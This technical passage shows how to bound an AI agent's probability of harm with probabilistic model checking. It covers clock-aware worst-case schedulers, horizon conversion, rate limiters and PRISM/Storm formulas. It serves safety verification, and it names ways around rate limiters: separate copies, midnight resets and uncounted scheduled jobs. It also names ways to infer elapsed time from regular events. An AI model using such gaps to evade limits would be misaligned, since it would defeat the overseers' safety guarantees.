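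For each step, the algorithm takes about as much work as it would for a chain, multiplied by the number of actions. For a chain, the analyst can compute the probability of harm for each number of steps and then average, but taking a separate maximum for each number of steps before averaging would assume that the agent knows in advance how many steps will fit. Such an agent could choose the direct attack whenever exactly two steps were coming, and the average would be 0.835.

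No real agent knows how many steps are to come, so the figure of 0.835 is inflated, but it is useful as an upper bound. In a uniform process, the timing of the steps doesn't affect which state comes next, so knowing the time is no more useful to the agent than knowing the number of steps to come. The bound therefore also holds for an agent with a clock.

### Self-loops as a makeshift clock

Adding self-loops to equalise the exit rates leaves every time-bounded probability in a chain unchanged, but in a CTMDP it can give a scheduler new information. Baier and colleagues show this with an example that can also describe two attacks. The horizon is half an hour. The direct attack takes an hour on average, while the two-stage attack takes an average of half an hour for the first stage and a quarter of an hour for the second.

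The agent makes its choice at the start and sees nothing more until the first move. The two-stage attack succeeds with probability 0.3996, slightly higher than 0.3935 for the direct attack. The analyst then adds self-loops to bring every exit rate to 4 per hour. If the first step is a self-loop, the agent can infer that time has passed, a quarter of an hour on average. It can then switch to the direct attack, which raises the probability of success to 0.4152.

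A scheduler without a clock cannot do this in the original model, which has no self-loops to observe. Adding self-loops before running the algorithm would therefore make it overestimate the risk from such a scheduler. But the higher figure still underestimates the risk from an agent that can watch a clock and change its plan at any moment. That agent would switch to the direct attack after about 16 minutes and succeed with probability 0.440. Faster self-loops bring the step-counting maximum closer to 0.440, because the number of steps then tracks elapsed time more accurately.

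### Dividing the horizon into ticks

*Time-Bounded Reachability in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Neuhäußer and Zhang, 2009) computes the maximum probability for schedulers with a clock. The method requires that a state's exit rate not depend on the chosen action, though different states may have different rates. The agent can then postpone its choice until it leaves the state. In the server example, postponing the choice raises the probability of a successful attack from 0.774 to 0.787, because an agent that has begun one attack can still switch to the other as time runs out.

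The best scheduler provably needs only the current state and the total time elapsed. One can find it by dividing the horizon t into k ticks of length τ = t/k and building an MDP in which each step is one tick. In a state with exit rate E, the process makes a move during a tick with probability 1 − e^(−Eτ) and otherwise stays where it is. The ordinary recurrence, with a maximum over the available choices, then gives the answer for k steps.

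The error comes from allowing at most one move per tick. If q is the highest exit rate, the probability of two or more moves in a tick is at most (qτ)²/2, so the total error over k ticks is at most (qt)²/(2k). The computed value is never too high, so the analyst has to add this bound to it.

For a tolerance ε, the number of ticks must be at least (qt)²/(2ε). With qt = 144 and ε = 10^−6, this is about 10 billion, so each tick lasts about eight microseconds. Fox and Glynn's method needed only 543 steps for the same agent when it had no choices left open. At a billion scalar multiplications a second, the computation would take about a minute and a half for the agent with two actions, and more than three years for a model with a million states and ten transitions from each.

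The number of ticks also grows with the square of the horizon. A one-year horizon requires about 1.4 × 10^15 ticks, which would take months to compute even for the small agent. Tightening the tolerance from 10^−6 to 10^−10 would multiply the number of ticks by 10,000, whereas for a chain it adds only about 10 per cent to the number of steps.

Besides computing a probability, the method records the most harmful action for each state and tick. Following the resulting timetable gives a probability of harm within ε of the maximum. A developer could use the timetable to see when in a deployment period a particular safeguard matters most.

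### Faster methods

The analyst often doesn't need ticks. In a uniform model, the maximum probability of harm for an agent with a clock lies between the maximum for an agent that counts steps and the maximum for one that knows the number of steps in advance. For the three-state agent with fast and quiet actions, these limits are 0.0341 and 0.0342, so a few hundred steps are enough to certify that the probability stays below 3.5 per cent even if the agent can read a clock. For the attack on the server, the limits are much further apart, at 0.762 and 0.835, but raising the common rate with faster self-loops brings them together.

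*Towards Efficient Analysis of Markov Automata* (Butkova, 2020) compares three algorithms for Markov automata, a related model in which choices take no time and are separate from the delays. FixStep uses ticks of equal length. Unif+ combines uniformization with schedulers that have no clock and doubles the rate in each round until the answer is accurate enough. SwitchStep, which is new in the thesis, searches for the moments when the best action changes and takes long steps between them.

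The equal ticks are usually far shorter than necessary. With a tolerance of 0.001, FixStep used ticks of about five millionths of a time unit on a model of a polling system, while SwitchStep covered five time units in one step. On a model of power management, SwitchStep's average step was about 8,000 times as long as a tick. FixStep usually exceeded the 20-minute limit on the larger models. Neither SwitchStep nor Unif+ was always faster than the other, and a small change in the horizon could increase Unif+'s running time from short to more than 20 minutes.

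Butkova also describes a method that simulates the model to find the states that matter and ignores the rest, with a guaranteed limit on the error. On a video-streaming model with 200 million states, it needed only about 270 of them and finished in about a second. On a queueing model, it explored 99.9 per cent of the states and took 331 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for Unif+ on the full model. These runs used a tolerance of 0.01, ten times a harm threshold of 0.1 per cent, so the method may not be as fast on strict harm properties.

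Leaving the AI's choices open may also mean that no procedure can always decide whether a time-bounded formula is true. Aziz and colleagues proved that such a procedure exists when the choices are fixed, but their proof relies on rational times, and the times at which the best action changes need not be rational, or even algebraic. In the half-hour example, the agent should switch when (ln 2)/3 hours remain. Butkova credits Daniel Stan with observing that such switching points could lead to a proof of undecidability.

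### An agent that can read a clock

A time-bounded guarantee proved only against schedulers without a clock doesn't cover an AI agent that can tell the time. If the threshold for the attack on the server were 0.77, the guarantee would hold for every scheduler without a clock but fail for an agent that checked the time once. An agent working on a company's systems can usually get the time from the operating system or a log.

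Removing these sources might not make the agent clockless. Any regular event that the agent can count, such as a status message every few minutes, works like the self-loops in the half-hour example. If the analyst leaves such events out of the model, the clockless maximum may be too low even for an agent that never sees the time. It is safer to assume that the agent has a clock, especially when the upper limit from uniformization is already below the threshold.

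The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Most AI agents are not trying to cause harm, and the scheduler's choices in these calculations can always depend on the exact state of the model. If the model had separate states for an alert that the human has read and one that nobody has seen, the scheduler could choose differently in each, while a real agent might have no way to tell them apart.

The maximum covers only the actions in the model. If the three-state agent could also switch off the alerts and the modeller had not included that action, the probability of harm could exceed 0.0341, whether or not the agent had a clock.

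## Can one kind of horizon be converted into the other, and which should a harm property use?

An analyst can turn a bound for k steps into a bound for t hours by adding the probability of an overrun, meaning that more than k steps happen within the t hours. Suppose that harm can occur only at a step, and that it occurs by time t. If it comes at one of the first k steps, the path reaches harm within k steps. If it comes later, more than k steps have happened by time t. Every path that reaches harm in time falls under one of these cases, so

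P(harm by time t) ≤ P(harm within k steps) + P(more than k steps by time t).

The argument holds even if the agent's speed depends on its behaviour, which matters because an agent may well be most dangerous when it is fastest. Suppose the probability of harm within 1,000 actions is at most 0.1 per cent, and the agent takes more than 1,000 actions on 0.2 per cent of days. The daily probability of harm is then at most 0.3 per cent, even if harm occurs on every one of those busy days.

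The inequality also holds for every scheduler, so the analyst can add the worst case of each term. The worst case for k steps already covers an agent with a clock, so the sum gives a time-bounded guarantee without the special algorithms for CTMDPs.

In the uniformized chain of the three-state agent, the number of steps in 24 hours has a Poisson distribution with mean 144. A larger k raises the probability of harm within k steps but makes an overrun less likely:

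| k | Harm within k steps | Overrun | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.00474 | 0.478 | 0.483 |
| 180 | 0.00593 | 0.00165 | 0.00758 |
| 190 | 0.00626 | 0.00011 | 0.00637 |
| 206 | 0.00679 | 0.0000005 | 0.00679 |

The mean is a very poor choice of step limit, because nearly half of all days exceed it. The best choice is 190 steps, which gives an upper bound of 0.00637 when the true value is 0.00474. This is low enough to certify a threshold of 1 per cent but not half a per cent. The bound is loose because it treats every day as having 190 steps. On the embedded chain, the best bound is about 0.031, more than six times the true value, because it treats every day as having three exposures when most have none.

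For this agent, the Poisson-weighted average gives the exact answer, so the inequality is unnecessary. The inequality is useful when the number of steps depends on what the agent does, or when the analyst knows little about the timing.

An average number of steps is not enough, though. If the analyst knows only that the mean is 144, the best general upper bound on the probability of more than k steps is 144/(k + 1), which follows from Markov's inequality. For k = 190, this bound is 0.75 instead of 0.00011.

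Model checkers use a similar split when they explore an infinite model only to a limited depth, as Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues do in *INFAMY*. *Model Checking CSL for Markov Population Models* (2011) keeps a finite set of states and uses the probability of leaving that set by time t to control accuracy.

The reverse conversion needs a minimum speed. If harm comes within k steps but after time t, fewer than k steps had happened by time t, so

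P(harm within k steps) ≤ P(harm by time t) + P(fewer than k steps by time t).

The last term is close to 1 for an agent that may sit idle, so a developer who wants to make claims in both units should start from the step bound.

### Rate limits

Logs are a weak basis for estimating the overrun term. If a developer has 500 days of logs with one busy day, the 95 per cent upper limit on the frequency of busy days is just under 1 per cent. Showing at the same confidence level that overruns happen on fewer than one day in 2,000 would take about 6,000 days without one, and the days would have to be independent and have the same chance of an overrun.

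If the software enforces a limit of k actions in any 24 hours, the overrun term is zero, so the probability of harm within 24 hours is at most the probability of harm within k steps. The earlier agent had a one in a million chance of harm per action and took 100,000 actions a day. A limit of 1,000 actions reduces its daily probability of harm from 9.5 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent, but at its usual speed the agent reaches that limit in about 14 minutes.

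The guarantee then depends on several premises about the limiter:

- It keeps one count for all copies of the agent. A hundred copies with separate limits of 1,000 can take 100,000 actions.
- It applies to every period of 24 hours. A quota that resets at midnight allows 2,000 actions between one noon and the next. Many limiters let unused allowance build up, so the analyst has to add the largest permitted burst to k.
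- The agent can't act through an uncounted channel, such as a scheduled job that it set up earlier.
- Every harmful event is a counted step, including events in the environment.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a limiter allows the three-state agent only one action, and the agent takes one that is out of scope. Damage still follows with probability 1 per cent. In the embedded chain, however, the probability of harm within one transition is zero, so an analyst who equated the agent's actions with the chain's transitions would wrongly certify the agent as perfectly safe.

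One remedy is to count the environment's moves as steps too, but a limiter on the agent can't slow those down. Attributing the harm to the action that started it is usually better. Each out-of-scope action then counts as harmful with probability 0.01, regardless of when the damage appears. This slightly overestimates the probability of harm within t hours, because it includes damage that appears later.

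Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that the world model should cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, with conservative overestimates where feasible. They also list hardware with a provable time limit or a remotely operated throttle among the "low-hanging fruit", since neither needs a complex specification. But a hardware throttle limits computation, so it limits tool calls only if every call requires some minimum amount of computation.

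### Fixed ticks

Another way to convert hours into steps is to divide time into ticks of length d. In the simplest version, the analyst uses I + Qd as the table of probabilities for one tick and runs the recurrence for t/d steps. This is the table of the uniformized chain with q = 1/d, so running it for exactly t/d steps replaces the Poisson number of steps with its mean.

With ten-minute ticks, this is the shortcut that gave zero for the three-state agent over ten minutes, although over 24 hours it is too high by less than one in ten million. Shorter ticks repair the ten-minute result gradually:

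| Tick | Ticks in ten minutes | Harm within ten minutes, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 8.3 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 11.6 |
| 1 second | 600 | 12.24 |
| exact value | | 12.25 |

The fixed-tick result is too high over 24 hours and too low over ten minutes, so without an error term it is not a safe upper or lower bound. For decision processes, the error term required billions of ticks. For a chain, the Poisson weights give a guaranteed error bound with a few hundred steps, so there is little reason not to use them.

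Ticks also can't be longer than the mean stay in the fastest state. With hourly ticks, I + Qd would make the probability of staying in the exposed state 1 − 6 = −5. An analyst who wants hourly steps can instead compute the matrix e^(Qd), which gives the probabilities of being in each state one hour later. If harm is absorbing, taking 24 steps with this matrix gives the exact 24-hour probability.

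Treating transitions of the embedded chain as hours gives the wrong probability. For the three-state agent, it gives 0.114 instead of 0.00474. That overestimate at least makes the developer more cautious, but the job queue from the PRISM lectures shows that the method can also underestimate. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, calculate that an empty queue fills up within 7.5 time units with probability 0.648. The probability within seven or eight transitions of the embedded chain is only 0.298, because the queue makes many more than eight transitions in that time. If a full queue were the harm and its probability had to stay below 0.5, counting transitions as time units would wrongly pass the system.

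Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that the embedded chain is sufficient for properties without a horizon. It is also sufficient for checking whether the probability of harm within a time limit is zero, because if harm can happen at all in a CTMC, it can happen within any length of time, however short. A developer therefore can't make harm impossible within one second without making it impossible altogether, though they can make it impossible within one step without ruling it out later.

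### Which horizon suits which claim

The choice depends mainly on what drives the risk:

| Claim | Horizon | What the claim also requires |
|---|---|---|
| harm during one task or within an action budget | steps, counted as executed calls | each harmful effect belongs to a counted call |
| harm per day or year of operation | time | known rates or an enforced speed limit, for all copies |
| harm that unfolds after the AI has stopped | time, continuing after the shutdown | a model of the environment without the AI |
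| harm before a human can respond | time | measured response times, including the slow ones |

A task may run longer than its step horizon. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, split the probability of ever reaching a target into the part within k steps and the part after them. The later part is at most the chance that, after k steps, the system has reached neither the target nor a state from which the target is unreachable. A task that finishes without harm ends in a state from which harm is unreachable. If every call has at least a 5 per cent chance of finishing the task, whatever came before, the chance that it is still running after 135 calls is below 0.1 per cent. Adding 0.1 percentage points to an upper bound on the probability of harm within 135 calls therefore gives a bound for the whole task. This method doesn't work for the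 three-state agent, because it never finishes.

Harm that occurs after the AI is switched off can push a deployment over a threshold it would otherwise narrowly meet. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the three-state agent could run for about 5.2 hours if only harm before shutdown counted. But there is a 0.33 per cent chance that an exposure is still open when the developer switches the agent off, and one in a hundred open exposures ends in harm even if the human keeps watching. Counting this harm reduces the longest permissible period to about five hours and one minute. The reduction is small because exposures are short. If someone exploited stolen data months later, nearly all the harm would come after the shutdown, and a horizon equal to the deployment period would exclude it.

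A harm property that depends on how quickly a human overseer responds should use a time horizon, because a step model contains only the probability that the overseer acts before the agent, not how long each takes. If the agent becomes faster, the analyst needs timing data to update the 99 per cent chance that the overseer acts first.

#### Stating both

For an agent that acts on real systems, it seems best to state both horizons, because each bound covers a weakness in the other. A general speed-up leaves the step-bounded probability unchanged, and extra log entries can lower it without making anyone safer. A developer might promise a probability of harm of at most 0.1 per cent within 1,000 executed calls, and at most 1,000 calls in any 24 hours across all copies. Under the premises above, the probability of harm within 24 hours is then also at most 0.1 per cent. An auditor can examine the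 calls and the limiter separately. If the developer later raises the limit to 2,000 calls, the step bound clearly needs a new proof for 2,000 steps.

Stating both a step bound and a time bound is less useful when the two are unconnected. If the step bound counts changes of abstract state and the time bound comes from guessed rates, the reader has two weak claims instead of one. The report of a harm property should therefore define a step as an event that an outsider can count.

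#### Steps alone

A step horizon alone is the better choice when there is no trustworthy timing data, for example because the logs come from a simulator whose tools respond instantly. The method in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) needs no timing data. It places a filter between an LLM agent and its tools. In each abstract state, the filter permits certain types of call, always including one that hands control to a human and ends the task. Only executed calls count as steps, so a blocked call doesn't use up any of the horizon.

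Baheri and Wei compute an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome within T calls from logs of states, actions and outcomes. The limit holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every controller that respects the filter, so a developer can replace the language model without recalculating it. In their tests, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes when using the same filter.

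The method works well with a rate limiter because neither depends on which language model is running. If the limiter allows one task of T calls a day, the certificate covers 24 hours. If it allows 20 such tasks a day, the union bound multiplies the certificate's limit on the probability of harm by 20.

Strict thresholds require a lot of data, however. For example, a type of call might have two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, in a model with 20 combinations of state and action to estimate at 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 logged calls without harm, by Baheri and Wei's formula, the chance of harm per call could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. Reducing this bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3.3 million harmless calls. With less data, a filter with such a strict limit would have to forbid the call.

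Outcomes can also depend on time even when the model leaves it out. The method assumes that the probabilities of a call's outcomes depend only on the abstract state and the action. If a deletion is more likely to be irreversible at night, when nobody is there to restore the file, the state has to include the hour or the analyst has to widen the bound. Baheri and Wei give a formula for widening it. A difference of 0.1 percentage points per call could add up to 5 percentage points over 50 calls, which is far more than most harm thresholds.

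### Writing the properties in PRISM and Storm

A PRISM model begins with a keyword for its type, such as dtmc, ctmc or mdp. The three-state agent with hourly rates is

```
ctmc
module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 operating, 1 exposed, 2 harm
  n : [0..13] init 0; // exposures so far
  [] s=0 -> 0.02 : (s'=1) & (n'=min(n+1,13));
  [] s=1 -> 5.94 : (s'=0) + 0.06 : (s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> 1 : (s'=2);
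endmodule
label "harm" = s=2;
```

For the embedded chain, the first line becomes dtmc, the rate 0.02 becomes 1, and the rates 5.94 and 0.06 become 0.99 and 0.01. For an agent with open choices, the first line becomes mdp, and the exposed state has two commands, one for the fast action and one for the quiet action. In a ctmc file, two commands for the same state would race instead of offering a choice.

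The common forms of harm property are then:

| Requirement or question | Model | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| harm within 24 steps | dtmc | `P<=0.12 [ F<=24 "harm" ]` |
| harm within 24 steps, worst case | mdp | `Pmax=? [ F<=24 "harm" ]` |
| harm within 24 hours | ctmc | `P<=0.005 [ F<=24 "harm" ]` |
| harm within 12 exposures | ctmc | `P<=0.12 [ F ("harm" & n<=12) ]` |
| more than 12 exposures in 24 hours | ctmc | `P=? [ F<=24 n>12 ]` |

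The bound 24 means steps or hours depending on the model, so a report should always name the model type next to the formula. Storm's query language, described in Storm's *Properties*, largely follows PRISM's and has the same convention.

The last formula in the table computes the overrun term of the conversion when a step is an exposure. It has the same form as an example in PRISM's *Property specification* that limits the probability of more than five errors within the first 100 time units. The query `R=? [ C<=24 ]`, described in PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, returns only the expected value of a count over 24 time units, here the mean number of steps, which is weak evidence about overruns.

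When delays have known limits instead of rates, such as a response that always takes between 5 and 15 minutes, the modeller can use a probabilistic timed automaton, a model with explicit clocks. According to PRISM's *Real-time Models*, the tool can check `Pmax=? [ F<=T target ]` on these models, as long as the target doesn't refer to a clock.

When a model has open choices, a threshold such as `P<=0.12` applies to every scheduler in both PRISM and Storm. A query for the probability itself has to specify Pmin or Pmax, and for harm it should be Pmax. Storm can also combine several thresholds in one query with the keyword `multi`, but the answer is yes if any single scheduler meets them all. One scheduler under which the agent never does harm would be enough, so a developer with two bounds should check each as a separate property.
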